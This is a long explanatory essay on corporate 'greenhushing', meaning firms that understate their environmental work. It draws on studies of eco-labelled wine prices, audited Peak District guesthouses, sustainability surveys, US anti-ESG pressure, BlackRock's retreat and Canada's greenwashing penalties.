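| The same bottle | Change in price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional grapes | None | $35.00 |
| Certified grapes, no label | +13% | $39.55 |
| Certified grapes, with a label | +13% − 20% = −7% | $32.55 |

The winery loses $7 by telling customers about its grapes. (The percentages are approximate because the equation uses logarithms. An exact conversion gives $39.98 and $32.73.)

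Sullivan's UCLA news article about the study, *For California vintners, it's not easy being green*, reports that labels drove prices 7 per cent below those of conventional wine. In the working paper, however, Delmas and Grant could not rule out that labelled and conventional wine cost the same, so the safer conclusion is that the label cancelled the premium.

Their main explanation is that customers misunderstood the label. In the United States, "organic wine" contains no added sulphites, preservatives that stop wine turning to vinegar. Wine "made from organically grown grapes" may contain them and keeps as well as any other. In a 2006 survey of 400 Californians, 66 per cent were familiar with organic wine but only 19 per cent knew the difference between the two labels. Tony Coturri, a winemaker with certified vineyards, kept the word "organic" off his bottles and called the popular attitude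 towards organic wine "a stigma".

The tasters' scores suggest the stigma was undeserved. Certified wines scored about 0.8 points higher than others, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. According to the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, later research by Delmas's team also contradicted the belief that eco-labelled wine is worse.

If worries about preservatives caused the penalty, it should be largest for expensive red wines, which people keep for years. Across the whole sample, the penalty was significant for reds and not for whites. But among the most expensive quarter of wineries, a label was associated with a price about 24 per cent lower for whites and about 23 per cent higher for reds, roughly the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Such detailed results are unreliable, though, because the whole study included only about 108 labelled wines.

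The main result is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from comparing each winery with itself and so relies heavily on wineries whose status changed. Only 15 became certified during the period. Without that comparison, the label's effect shrinks to an insignificant 2 per cent. Sixteen wineries, roughly half of those with certificates, mentioned the certification on their bottles, which would be odd if doing so reliably lowered their prices by a fifth.

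Another difficulty is that the study uses the prices producers suggested to shops. Delmas and Grant regard these as the winemaker's educated expectation of what the market will pay. Like the students' guesses about the average consumer, they show what someone believed about customers. They may also reflect the winemaker's costs. Delmas and Grant cite studies in which organic certification added 10 to 15 per cent to a winery's costs for the first three or four years, so a suggested price that is 13 per cent higher may partly be an attempt to recover that money.

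*Eco-Premium or Eco-Penalty?* (Delmas and Lessem, 2017) reports an experiment in which customers chose between wines themselves. They preferred wine with an eco-label when it was cheap and wine without one when it was expensive. Delmas and Lessem suggest that people may take the label as a sign of lower quality. The experiment is better evidence that buyers of expensive wine distrust the label, but it also gives makers of cheap wine a reason to advertise their certification.

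### Guesthouses in the Peak District

The 30 per cent figure from Font and colleagues also comes from firms whose customers are buying comfort and pleasure. The 31 businesses, mostly bed and breakfasts and holiday cottages, held the Environmental Quality Mark, a certificate created by the national park authority. Each owner described the business's practices in writing, a qualified auditor visited to check them, and an independent panel decided whether to award the certificate. Font and colleagues took 1,389 statements from these audits, looked for each one on the business's website and found 407.

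The owners' websites show how they imagined their guests. The audits tended to present a walk from the front door as a way to reduce emissions, and the websites tended to present it as a convenience. Only one website mentioned climate change.

Eight owners and managers explained their choices in interviews. Some said that guests think environmentally friendly cleaning products clean less thoroughly. One owner's view was that "'quality' is better than 'eco'". Another business did not mention carbon footprints because its guests were paying a lot and it did not want to restrict their stay. A third was happy to try new practices but saw no point in publishing them, since few people look for green holidays. Only the remark about cleaning products is about guests expecting a worse room. Guests who resent being lectured may still expect an excellent room, and those with no interest in the subject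 will skip that part of the website.

Five-star businesses communicated 40 per cent of their audited actions, four-star businesses 27 per cent and three-star businesses 12 per cent. This is consistent with guests suspecting green hotels of skimping, because a five-star rating reassures them about comfort, much as a guarantee of strength reassures someone buying tyres. Font and colleagues suggest instead that owners of higher-rated businesses are more comfortable presenting themselves as custodians of the area. Expensive hotels can probably also afford better websites, which could explain some of the difference.

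The 30 per cent figure does not mean that owners were hiding the other 70 per cent. An audit collects facts that few guests would look for, such as the results of a biodiversity survey. The audit form also asked how the business informed its customers, and some used leaflets or conversation, which the researchers did not count. The researchers interviewed owners rather than guests, so the study can't show whether more information would have put guests off.

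Font's later article, *The impact of the Green Claims Directive for sustainable hospitality* (2024), attributes greenhushing to fear of criticism from both environmentally conscious and anti-green customers. Such customers object to what the business stands for, whatever they think of its accommodation.

### Winemakers who reject green marketing

Researchers from the University of Michigan and Canada's Western University interviewed wineries that were leaders in sustainable practices and found that some owners dislike green marketing itself. The Erb Institute's summary of the interviews divides the wineries' motives for staying quiet into avoidance (fearing a bad reaction) and rejection (objecting to certification or green branding). The last column of the table lists what might persuade each kind of winery to speak.

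| Motive | What the winery avoids or rejects | What might change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Complaints from investors or staff about the cost | Proof that the practice saves money |
| Avoidance | Accusations of greenwashing or hypocrisy | Claims that critics can verify |
| Avoidance | Seeming odd or "hippie" to other winemakers | More neighbours doing the same |
| Rejection | Certification and reporting that are expensive or restrictive | Cheaper or more flexible schemes |
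| Rejection | Labels that have become diluted and overused | Stricter labels |
| Rejection | An identity built on sustainability instead of tradition and quality | Possibly nothing |

None of these categories exactly matches the fear that customers will expect worse wine. The closest is the preference for an identity based on tradition and quality, which could be a response to customers or just the winemaker's own idea of the business. Winemakers who worry about seeming odd are worried about what other winemakers think. An executive at a top winery recalled that people used to see green growers as hippies and anti-capitalists, but said that the winery's farming costs per acre were below the industry standard and that its vines lived for 50 years instead of the average 13. If so, that winery did not have to sacrifice quality or spend more to protect the environment.

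Rejection is strategic only if the winery stays silent because it expects silence to be more profitable. Forgoing certification because it is too expensive is an ordinary business decision. So is forgoing it to stay free to change treatments when bad weather threatens the crop, a reason Delmas and Grant also mention. But the cost of certification does not explain why a winery says nothing on its own website.

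Objections to diluted labels are harder to classify. One winemaker explained staying quiet by saying "greenwashing pisses me off", which sounds more like anger than calculation. However, a label that poor performers also carry gives buyers little information, so a winery that drops it out of anger loses little. Raising the reward would separate the two motives. If a trustworthy label brought in an extra $5 a bottle, only a winemaker who objected on principle would still refuse to use it.

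Researchers can't run that test through interviews, and citing a principle is more flattering than admitting a fear of losing sales. Falchi and colleagues think some firms do act from conviction, and that promising them higher prices for speaking up could even backfire. This silence is still deliberate, so it counts as greenhushing, but the formal models don't explain it because they assume a firm will speak whenever doing so is profitable.

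Mike Benziger, a biodynamic winemaker whom Delmas and Grant quote, found a way to tell customers about his methods without putting them off. He talked about the wine's quality first, hoped that people would ask how he made it, and then told them.

### Where a green label helps

The evidence about customers comes mainly from small firms in tourism and wine, and the survey of British hotels by Nieto-Garcia and colleagues is also limited to hospitality. The expectation that a greener product will be worse should matter most where buyers can't judge quality before they pay and believe that firms sacrifice quality to be greener. Users of an AI system might similarly believe that its safeguards reduce its quality. This expectation can't explain why electric utilities understated their emission cuts, because electricity from a gas plant works as well as electricity from a coal plant.

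In some markets, though, customers expect greener products to be better. Many people think organic food is tastier and healthier, and Delmas and Grant report that its American retail sales rose from $3.8 billion in 1997 to $16.7 billion in 2006. Luchs and colleagues note that green products have sold relatively well in personal care and poorly in household cleaning, which fits their distinction between products valued for gentleness and those valued for strength. If a baby-food company kept quiet about its organic ingredients, the reason would probably not be a fear that parents would expect worse food.

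## How common greenhushing is, and the effect of political pressure

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of firms that greenhush, because counting them requires evidence of what they hide. The best studies have such evidence, but only from audits of 31 tourism businesses, lists of one index's members and the fuel records of 54 utilities. For companies in general, researchers have mostly questioned managers or read what companies publish. Managers may exaggerate the work that supposedly continues in private. A company's publications can show that it has gone quiet about its environmental work, but not whether it is still doing any.

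### South Pole's surveys

The best-known figure comes from the consultancy South Pole, which surveyed the heads of sustainability at over 1,200 large companies in 12 countries. Its press release, *Going green, then going dark* (2022), announced that one in four companies with science-based targets (targets for cutting emissions in line with climate science) did not plan to publicise them. The web page for the full report, *Net Zero and Beyond* (2022), gives the share as 23 per cent and describes the finding more narrowly, saying that these companies had decided not to publicise their milestones "beyond what is mandated".

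A company can publish everything the law requires and still give this answer, so the answer doesn't necessarily mean secrecy. According to the press release, companies judged for themselves whether their targets were science-based. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks such targets, requires companies to list them publicly, so a company with an approved target can decline to advertise it but can't hide it. Because targets are promises, we can learn little from the survey about what companies have achieved.

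Some companies may also have kept quiet because they had nothing newsworthy to report. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'greenhushing' and is it really a cause for concern?* quotes Jason Jay of MIT's business school as saying that the first company to go net zero gets press coverage, but nobody cares about the 347th.

For the next edition, South Pole surveyed 1,400 companies. *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024) reported that 58 per cent were deliberately reducing their climate communications, but this figure covers only companies that found communication as difficult as before or more difficult. South Pole does not give the size of that group, but 44 per cent of the whole sample found communication more difficult. If the group included only that 44 per cent, as South Pole's summary of its *Net Zero Report 2024* implies, about 26 per cent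 of the whole sample were cutting back (0.58 × 0.44). The share would reach 58 per cent only if no company had found communication easier. Monash Lens, an Australian university's magazine, soon reported, without this qualification, that 58 per cent of companies were cutting back.

The surveys can't show a trend either. In the 2024 edition, 18 per cent of companies did not plan to publicise their science-based targets at all, compared with the 23 per cent in 2022 who would not go beyond the legal minimum. That might be a decline, or the questions might have differed. For the following edition, South Pole (2025) surveyed only financial institutions. Of the 350 surveyed, 53 per cent were increasing their communications about net zero, and 27 per cent were making more conservative claims.

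### NewClimate Institute's criticism

The German research group NewClimate Institute doubts that the trend exists. In *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing*, it objects that greenhushing has no agreed definition and that South Pole did not check companies' answers. Writers do use the term in different ways. Trellis' *Half-truths and hidden lies*, for example, applies it to companies that publicly support climate action while lobbying against it, and so look better than they are.

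The 2024 survey shows why companies' own reports need checking. 79 per cent of the companies surveyed had a net-zero date of 2030 or earlier, and 81 per cent said they were on track to meet their target. South Pole itself wondered whether this was realistic. If sustainability chiefs overestimated their progress, they may also have overestimated how much work their companies were doing without publicising it.

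NewClimate Institute also points out that South Pole provides carbon credits, but doesn't explain why this matters. Many companies bought credits to call themselves or their products carbon neutral. If they stop making such claims, they have less reason to buy credits, so South Pole has a commercial interest in treating the withdrawal of a green claim as a loss.

NewClimate Institute examined more than 70 corporate climate strategies from 2022 onwards and found companies withdrawing claims they could not support. The food company Danone stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral, but also promised to cut methane emissions from its fresh milk by 30 per cent by 2030. Beauchamp, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, reports that Danone has already cut them by 25 per cent. Anyone who counted only the words "carbon neutral" would conclude that Danone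 had gone quiet, although it was giving the public better information than before.

This evidence is also limited, because the strategies mostly belong to large multinationals that campaigners watch closely, and analysts who read published strategies can't see what a company has left out. NewClimate Institute also defines greenhushing as backsliding from transparent, well-supported communication, which excludes companies that never communicated at all.

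Despite this criticism, the figure of about a quarter is still valid as a measure of what sustainability chiefs at large, climate-conscious companies say they intend. It is similar to an estimate by Singh and colleagues that up to a quarter of firms greenhush. But the criticism means that the 58 per cent cannot be applied to companies in general, and that the claim that greenhushing is spreading is unsupported.

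### American companies since 2025

The ratings firm EcoVadis (2025) surveyed 400 executives at American companies with revenue above $1 billion. This survey is the source of the claim that 39 per cent of large American companies have kept up their investment in sustainability but publicise it less. That figure combines two of the five answers that ESG Dive (2025) lists.

| Answer | Share of executives |
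|---|---|
| Investment is unchanged | 48% |
| Investing more but promoting it less | 31% |
| Still investing but not talking about it publicly | 8% |
| Investing less | 7% |
| Investing the minimum needed to comply with the law | 6% |

The answers add up to 100 per cent, but none fits a company that invested more and publicised it as much as before. If executives chose from this list, those at such companies had to pick an answer that was partly wrong, and some may have picked "promoting it less". The sample also included managers in procurement, finance and IT, who may know little about their company's publicity. A third of the executives admitted to knowingly reporting sustainability data based on inaccurate estimates, which is a reason to doubt their other answers.

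Richard Eyram, an EcoVadis executive, gave more concrete examples in Fast Company Middle East's *Big companies are still investing in sustainability*. Some companies with decades of environmental work had told him they would probably not publish a sustainability report that year, or had removed material from their websites. One had replaced "climate" in its job titles with something like "energy efficiency". If its staff kept doing the same work, the company was greenhushing, but someone who searched its website for "climate" might conclude that the work had stopped.

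For the other much-quoted study of 2025, published in *Harvard Business Review*, Cooper and Hawkins examined the public statements, policies and governance of 75 American and European companies between April 2024 and April 2025. The study is often called a survey, but they did not use a questionnaire. Cooper (2026) gives the results in *Action in the Backlash Era*, a set of conference slides.

| Group | Share of companies | Public signs |
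|---|---|---|
| Retreating | 13% | Cut programmes, weakened targets or left coalitions |
| Holding pattern | 40% | Changed nothing and did not reaffirm commitments |
| Reaffirming | 13% | Repeated commitments publicly |
| Accelerating | 32% | Announced new targets or more investment |

The last three groups make up the 85 per cent of companies that "maintained or expanded" their programmes. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) contrasts this figure with the 16 per cent of companies that publicly reaffirmed their commitments, and quotes the study's conclusion that greenhushing is widespread. But the accelerating companies were also speaking publicly, so only the 40 per cent in the holding pattern could have been greenhushing. Cooper and Hawkins had no private records to confirm that these companies' programmes were still running, and would have counted a company that quietly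 closed its programme as having maintained it.

A second round, which ran to January 2026, suggests that these categories are unstable. The share of companies in each category hardly changed, but 47 per cent of the companies moved from one category to another. Either companies often change their public position, or the signs are too ambiguous to classify companies reliably.

The most direct survey question is in BSR and GlobeScan's *State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026), where over 60 per cent of 124 sustainability professionals said that their companies take more action than they communicate. This is close to the definition of understatement but leaves out intent. Any large company does things it never mentions, and sustainability staff may feel that their employer gives their work too little attention.

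The same survey casts some doubt on the idea that the work continues undisturbed. Budgets fell at 34 per cent of the companies between 2025 and 2026 and rose at 15 per cent, yet 90 per cent of respondents said their companies were maintaining or increasing implementation. So at least 24 per cent reported a smaller budget but no reduction in work. Their companies may have already finished the expensive part, or the respondents may not have wanted to admit that their programmes were shrinking.

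### How political pressure works

Many Republican politicians see ESG investing as an attempt to deprive oil, gas and coal companies of capital. In 2021, Texas passed a law that stops public bodies in the state from doing business with certain financial firms. According to the World Economic Forum, the reason was that those firms had said they would consider concerns about fossil fuels when investing. One study estimated that the law cost local borrowers up to $532 million in extra interest over eight months.

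If officials penalize firms for the climate policies they declare, firms have a reason to stop declaring them. Suppose a bank earns $20 million a year from Texan public bodies and would lose that business by advertising its climate policy, which gains it $5 million elsewhere. The bank should stop advertising the policy, but it has to abandon it only if officials can discover it in some other way. Political pressure should therefore lead firms to keep quiet about conduct that officials can't easily observe and to change conduct that they can.

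Interviewed for Wendling's BBC article *'Greenhushing': Are businesses staying silent about climate pledges?* (2025), Hilton says that state legislators have proposed hundreds of anti-ESG bills, and that Texas and California put opposite pressures on companies. A company can't easily say one thing publicly in Texas and another in California, so saying little may offend the fewest people.

State attorneys general add the threat of investigation. In July 2025, Florida's attorney general subpoenaed the SBTi and CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' emissions data, and accused them of belonging to a "climate cartel". Two months later, 16 Republican states attacked the way Google and other technology companies use renewable energy certificates. Trellis suggests that intimidation may be the main aim, whether or not the cases reach court. If companies stop reporting to such organisations, outsiders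 will lose some of the evidence they need to tell whether a silent company is still pursuing its climate goals or has abandoned them.

Since January 2025 the federal government has been hostile too. President Trump has called for more oil drilling, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has backed away from its 2024 rule on climate disclosure. Trellis reports that a large American company with a substantial fleet of electric vehicles refused to be profiled. An employee explained, "Trump hates EVs. We don't want a target on our backs." The company is anonymous, but the case is unusually good evidence of greenhushing because it includes a real achievement, a refusal to publicise it and a stated political motive.

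It is less clear how much greenhushing is due to political pressure. South Pole described greenhushing in 2022, more than two years before Trump returned to office, although Texas had already passed its law by then. Companies in the 2024 survey mostly blamed regulation and scrutiny, and NewClimate Institute notes that French and Swedish companies admitted to greenhushing most often. Among the financial institutions in the 2025 survey, 43 per cent in Britain were making more conservative claims, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. In Europe, laws against false green claims are a more likely reason than American politics. In Cooper's second round, the share of companies reinforcing their commitments rose by 12 percentage points in the United States and fell by 6 in Europe, though in a sample of 75, a handful of companies could account for changes of that size.

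### Silence or retreat

A company's audits, purchase records, capital spending and votes at shareholder meetings can show whether it is still doing the environmental work it has gone quiet about.

| What the company says | What the other evidence shows | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than before | The work continues | Greenhushing, if the silence is deliberate |
| Less than before | The work has shrunk or stopped | Retreat |
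| The same as before | The work has shrunk or stopped | Greenwashing |
| Drops a vague claim and publishes better data | The work continues | Correction |

Registration records would easily show whether the company with the electric vehicles was still replacing petrol vans with electric ones. Its refusal to be profiled was greenhushing if it was still replacing them, and part of a retreat from environmental action if it had stopped.

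BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, is a harder case. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, told company leaders in 2020 that climate risk is investment risk. In August 2022 Texas put BlackRock on its list of financial companies that boycott energy companies. Fink said in June 2023 that he had stopped using the term "ESG" because people had turned it into a political weapon, but that BlackRock would keep discussing decarbonisation with the companies it invests in.

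BlackRock's votes suggest that it changed more than its vocabulary. It supported 47 per cent of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters in the year to June 2021 and about 4 per cent in the year to June 2024. BlackRock says that many of the later proposals were too prescriptive or had little economic merit. Because the proposals did change, the totals can't show whether BlackRock also became less willing to support similar ones. A fairer test would compare its votes on nearly identical proposals at the same companies in different years.

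In January 2025 BlackRock also left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, an alliance of investment firms, and told clients that leaving would not change how it managed their money. Texas took BlackRock off the list that June. The company's votes and alliance membership were public, so dropping the word "ESG" could not hide them. BlackRock went quiet about ESG and probably also retreated from it, at least in its voting.

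Leaving a climate alliance is, by itself, weak evidence that a bank has retreated from its climate commitments. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which HSBC left in July 2025, had nearly 150 members at its peak, and its members voted to disband it that October. Some former members may have kept their lending policies. Cooper's slides list one American bank that left a coalition but kept its programmes and commitments. The bank's loans to oil and coal companies over the following years would show whether it meant to keep those commitments.

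The Bud Light boycott is often mentioned in this debate, though it had nothing to do with the environment. In April 2023 Bud Light sent a personalised can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, who showed it to her followers. Conservatives called for a boycott, and the American revenue of Bud Light's brewer, Anheuser-Busch InBev, fell by 10.5 per cent in the second quarter. The company said it had never meant to be part of a discussion that divides people, and Bud Light returned to safer advertising about sport and music.

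This was a retreat rather than greenhushing, because the promotion was entirely publicity and the company had nothing to continue in private once it stopped. The case matters mainly for what other managers may have learned from it. A single social media post cost the company far more than it could have hoped to earn, and managers who remember that may decide that posting about solar panels is not worth the risk either.

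Some companies have clearly cut back their climate plans. The Daily Climate's *Corporate climate promises are collapsing as companies retreat from green goals* summarises a Bloomberg report that names Coca-Cola, BP and FedEx among those dropping or weakening their goals. BP did so publicly, announcing in February 2025 that it would spend more on oil and gas and cut its planned investment in low-carbon energy by over $5 billion a year.

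However, a company that changes its target is not necessarily retreating. In *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Jones distinguishes strategic retreat from technical recalibration, such as correcting a baseline, and from resetting a target whose original assumptions no longer hold. He advises companies to explain which kind of change they are making.

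### Reports, earnings calls and emissions

Researchers who track what large numbers of companies say about sustainability get different results depending on which communications they examine. Bloomberg Green found that mentions of sustainability terms in the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies fell by 76 per cent in three years, according to Trellis. Managers use these calls to discuss results with investors, so the fall is consistent with managers thinking that investors had lost interest in the subject or come to dislike it. Some of the fall may also come from companies that now say "efficiency" or "resilience" instead.

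Formal disclosure has held up better. Jones reports that 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. In the Russell 3000, which also includes many smaller companies, the share was 34 per cent and had barely changed since 2022. *Half US public companies are now creating climate solutions* (Serafeim and Lu, 2026) examines companies' mandatory annual reports to the SEC. In climate-relevant industries, 49.6 per cent of companies described work on climate solutions in their reports for 2023, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. These data end before the pressure of 2025. *Sustainability reporting is down in 2025 but companies appear to be staying* (Fenwick, 2025) reports that companies published fewer sustainability reports that year or published them later. Still, the SEC filings show that a company can say less on investor calls while disclosing more to the regulator.

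Evidence about companies' conduct is mixed. The accounting firm PwC studied about 4,000 companies that reported climate commitments to CDP and found that 16 per cent had weakened their goals, while 37 per cent had raised them. The Economist's *Remarkable rise of 'greenhushing' where companies keep quiet and carry on* took this as a sign that companies were continuing their climate work. PwC's third annual report on decarbonisation puts the share that cut back at 18 per cent. But a company that abandons its goals may also stop reporting to CDP, so these samples probably miss some of the companies that cut back.

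Deloitte's *C-suite Sustainability Report 2025* (2025) asked executives about particular actions, which are harder to exaggerate than general commitment. The share who said their companies were buying renewable energy to cut emissions fell from 49 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2025, and the share who said they were setting sustainability criteria for suppliers fell from 47 to 38 per cent. Five other actions also became less common. Different executives may have answered each year, but declines in seven actions suggest that companies did cut back somewhat.

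Jones found that 58 per cent of S&P 500 companies with a target for their direct emissions reported flat or rising emissions between 2021 and 2025. Some of these companies grew, and some may have become more efficient without cutting their total. But if a company stops talking about its target after its emissions have risen, it has no cut to understate, and its silence makes it look better than it is.

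## What silence costs, and how disclosure rules change it

A firm that hides an achievement harms other people as well as itself. Suppose two paint makers charge the same price, and one has halved its emissions without telling anyone. A builder who would prefer to buy from the cleaner firm has to guess, and will choose the wrong one half the time. Investors cannot tell the firms apart either, so the cleaner one pays more for capital than it should and the dirtier one pays less.

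The head of the carbon credit exchange Climate Impact X complained in Bloomberg Law's *Greenhushing Can Keep Costs Higher, Climate Impact X CEO Says* (2025) that greenhushing does not help the financial system raise money for cutting emissions. The exchange profits when companies buy credits, so its head has a financial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### What rivals fail to learn

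Silence also affects firms that might have copied the achievement. If a brewery spends $200,000 finding out that it can reuse waste heat and tells nobody, the next brewery has to spend the same sum or go without. Ben Lewis, who co-wrote the sustainability index study, told the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that environmental practices spread widely when prominent companies such as Walmart adopt them. In MIT Sloan's *What is greenhushing?*, Jason Jay worries less about large American and European companies than about smaller firms there and large firms elsewhere, which the norm of acting on climate change has not yet reached.

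Trellis adds that a company feels less pressure to act when a rival retreats or goes quiet, and gives this as one reason for the wave of departures from the U.S. Plastics Pact and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2025. Because those departures were public, they suggest that open retreat leads other companies to retreat, but they are not evidence that silence has the same effect.

How much rivals lose depends on whom the firm withholds information from. Wren Montgomery, a co-author of the winery study, told Marketing Dive that companies may be more open within their industry even as they tell the public less. If the brewery explains its heat system at a trade conference but leaves it off the bottle, other brewers can still copy it. Drinkers don't learn about it, and neither do campaigners who might have asked other brewers why they hadn't done the same.

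### How silence can reduce action

A firm that stays silent loses the money that publicity would have earned, which can lead it to drop environmental projects. Suppose a bus maker could spend $10 million on a cleaner model that would bring in $8 million from ordinary sales and $3 million from customers attracted by its environmental record. The project makes $1 million if the company publicizes it but loses $2 million otherwise, so a company that expects to stay silent will cancel it.

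Seldon (2026), a climate investor, reports in *In 2023, I wrote that the greatest threat to the climate was activists* having seen fear of criticism keep companies from investing in cleaner technology. Endera, a company in Seldon's fund, builds both electric and conventional buses, and critics can ask why a climate company still sells vehicles that burn fuel. Seldon has seen companies like this held back. The fund makes money when they grow, and Seldon gives no figures for how much they would otherwise have invested.

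Seldon also says that greenhushing shows up in product lines that never launch. These are better described as a consequence of greenhushing, because a company that gets no credit for one project has less reason to start another.

There is some statistical evidence that talking leads to action. In *Talk, but don't talk too much*, Reppmann, Maibaum and colleagues (2025) followed 820 listed American companies over 15 years. They analysed each company's texts to measure how much it talked about sustainability, then compared this with separate data on what it did. Companies that talked more went on to do more, but only up to a point, after which more talk led to less action. The action tended to be symbolic at first, with more substantive changes coming later.

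A plausible reason is that employees and outsiders can hold managers to a public statement. The study supports this, because the curve rose and fell more steeply when outside stakeholders monitored the company more closely. For example, if moderate talk raised a lightly monitored company's later action by 4 points on some scale and excessive talk then lowered it by 2, a closely monitored company's action might rise by 8 points and then fall by 4.

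A company that says very little should then do less in later years if it goes quieter, though saying less might help one that already talks too much. But companies also talk about projects they have already decided on, so talk can precede action without causing it. For example, a company that had approved a new solar plant would probably mention it before building it.

### Whether silence pays shareholders

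*Value of Silence*, a working paper by Singh, Malshe, Bart, Colicev and Netessine, compares what firms do for the environment with what they say about it. Basiouny (2026), in *When Firms Do More Than They Say*, reports that a gap between the two is associated with higher abnormal stock returns afterwards. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if silence were mainly a cost to the firm, since shareholders should then do worse.

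The estimate that up to a quarter of firms greenhush comes from the same paper. Its definition, as Hulbert (2026) quotes it in *Sounds of silence*, covers both "strategic downplay" and "deliberate silence" about substantive improvements, so it corresponds to understatement as a whole.

Any count based on such a gap depends on the cutoffs researchers choose. For example, they might call a firm a greenhusher if it is in the top half of the sample for action and the bottom half for communication. A quarter of all firms would then qualify by chance if action and communication were unrelated. A gap also doesn't show that a firm stayed silent on purpose, so "up to a quarter" is best read as an upper limit on deliberate silence.

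The result for share prices can arise because investors learn about a firm's improvements late, so it doesn't show that silence makes the firm more valuable. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and it has made its factories more efficient without announcing it, with savings worth another $10 a share. Once the savings appear in its profits, the price rises to $110, an abnormal return of 10 per cent. If the company had announced the improvement and investors had believed it, the price would have reached $110 immediately and the later abnormal return would have been zero.

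In this example, the high return is a sign that silence had kept the share price too low. Investors who sold during the silence lost $10 a share to those who bought. If the company needed to raise $10 million during that time, it would have to issue 100,000 shares at $100 instead of about 90,900 at $110, and the extra shares would dilute existing owners' holdings.

Silence might still have caused some of the higher returns, for instance by sparing the firm a boycott. Or good managers may tend both to cut waste and to avoid boasting, in which case the silence would have no effect on returns. An association between the gap and later returns doesn't show which explanation is right.

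*Corporate Green Pledges*, which used news articles to date American companies' promises to cut emissions, found that the announcements significantly raised share prices, especially in polluting industries. The companies' emissions then fell considerably. The share price gains conflict with the losses that Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found among companies joining Climate Leaders, but not with *Value of Silence*, because companies may gain at once when they announce good news and later when they hide it. The comparison is imperfect because a pledge is only a promise.

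### The case for silence

Publicity can also bring damaging attacks. Gies College of Business (2026), part of the University of Illinois, describes research in which media attention to climate change hurt highly visible firms more than others. It hurt firms most when the press gave them more credit for climate action than they deserved. A firm that gets less credit than it deserves should have less to fear from scrutiny, although it may still prefer to avoid it.

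Silence may even be better for the environment if an attack could end a programme. Suppose a company's electric vans avoid 10,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Publicity would persuade other firms to avoid another 2,000, but it might also provoke politicians into forcing the company to give up the vans. All 12,000 tonnes would then be lost, so publicity is worthwhile only if the chance of that backlash is below one in six (2,000 divided by 12,000). The company that refused to let Trellis profile its electric fleet may have reasoned this way.

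A programme nobody knows about is easy to close, which is a weakness of this defence. If a new chief executive sells the vans, no customer will complain and no journalist will ask why. Nieto-Garcia and colleagues list weaker accountability among the drawbacks of silence, and over several years that loss of accountability could outweigh the protection silence gives.

Another defence of silence is that fewer claims may mean fewer false ones. NewClimate Institute welcomed the withdrawal of unsupported carbon-neutral claims for this reason. Whether the public ends up better informed depends on whether the firms that withdraw had been making true claims or false ones.

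| Claims withdrawn | True claims left | False claims left | Share of remaining claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 true, 30 false | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 30 true, 10 false | 30 | 30 | 50% |

The last row describes a market where honest firms leave first, and some wineries behave this way. Smith Business Insight's *When Green Companies Opt for Hush Over Hype* (2026) reports that Montgomery began the study after hearing about a well-known winery in Canada's Niagara region that played down its impressive credentials. In 48 formal interviews in Niagara, California and Oregon, she and her colleagues heard from growers who took rivals' exaggerations almost as a personal insult. When an honest grower stops making green claims, the remaining claims become less reliable, which gives the next honest grower another reason to stop.

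If exaggeration by some firms causes silence in others, rules against exaggeration could increase honest claims as well as reduce false ones. The Erb Institute draws this conclusion from the same interviews, and says credible standards are needed to restore the value of sustainability labels. But the rules also have to leave honest firms confident that they can speak safely.

### Two kinds of scrutiny

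The effect of scrutiny on that confidence depends on what critics attack. Checks on accuracy encourage firms to report honestly, and may have done so among the utilities that Kim and Lyon studied. Accusations of hypocrisy encourage silence instead, as they did among the index members that Carlos and Lewis studied.

A hypothetical manufacturer has cut its emissions by 10,000 tonnes but has also polluted a river. It earns $10 of goodwill for every tonne it claims. If somebody checks its figures, it can expect to lose $30 for every tonne by which the claim is too high or too low. If critics are ready to call it a hypocrite, any claim costs it $160,000. The table shows the result of each choice in thousands of dollars.

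| Cut the firm reports | No scrutiny | Accuracy checks | Hypocrisy charge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 tonnes | 50 | −100 | −110 | −260 |
| 10,000 tonnes (the truth) | 100 | 100 | −60 | −60 |
| 15,000 tonnes | 150 | 0 | −10 | −160 |

Without scrutiny, the firm exaggerates. When its claims are checked for accuracy, its best choice is to tell the truth. If it faces a charge of hypocrisy, it does best by saying nothing, whether or not its claims are checked.

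The two studies also observed different choices. Kim and Lyon's measure needs a reported figure, so it leaves out companies that reported none, while Carlos and Lewis recorded whether companies said anything at all. Pressure from environmental groups also made utilities less likely to join the registry, so scrutiny may have made the reports more accurate but fewer.

The same organisation can apply both kinds of pressure, so Kim and Lyon couldn't separate them by counting Sierra Club members. A better test would compare firms that face regular audits with firms that face campaigns over unrelated misconduct. It would count the errors in each group's reports and the firms in each group that don't report.

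Lewis suggests that campaigners would achieve more by working with industry leaders than by stoking outrage that silences them. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* similarly recommends that campaigners not overreact when companies disclose. Campaigners who follow this advice can still demand that the company clean up the river, without treating its accurate emissions report as a further offence.

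### Penalties for unsupported claims

Canada is an example of how companies react to a law against greenwashing. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies to support their environmental claims. A claim about a product's environmental benefits needs an adequate and proper test. For a claim about a whole business or activity, the company must provide adequate and proper substantiation under an "internationally recognized methodology", which the Act did not define.

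The maximum penalty for a company is C$10 million for a first violation or three times what it gained from the claim, whichever is greater. If the gain can't reasonably be calculated, 3 per cent of worldwide revenue is used instead of the tripled gain. For a company with revenue of C$50 billion, that is C$1.5 billion. A one in a thousand chance of the full penalty is an expected cost of C$1.5 million, which is more than most web pages are worth.

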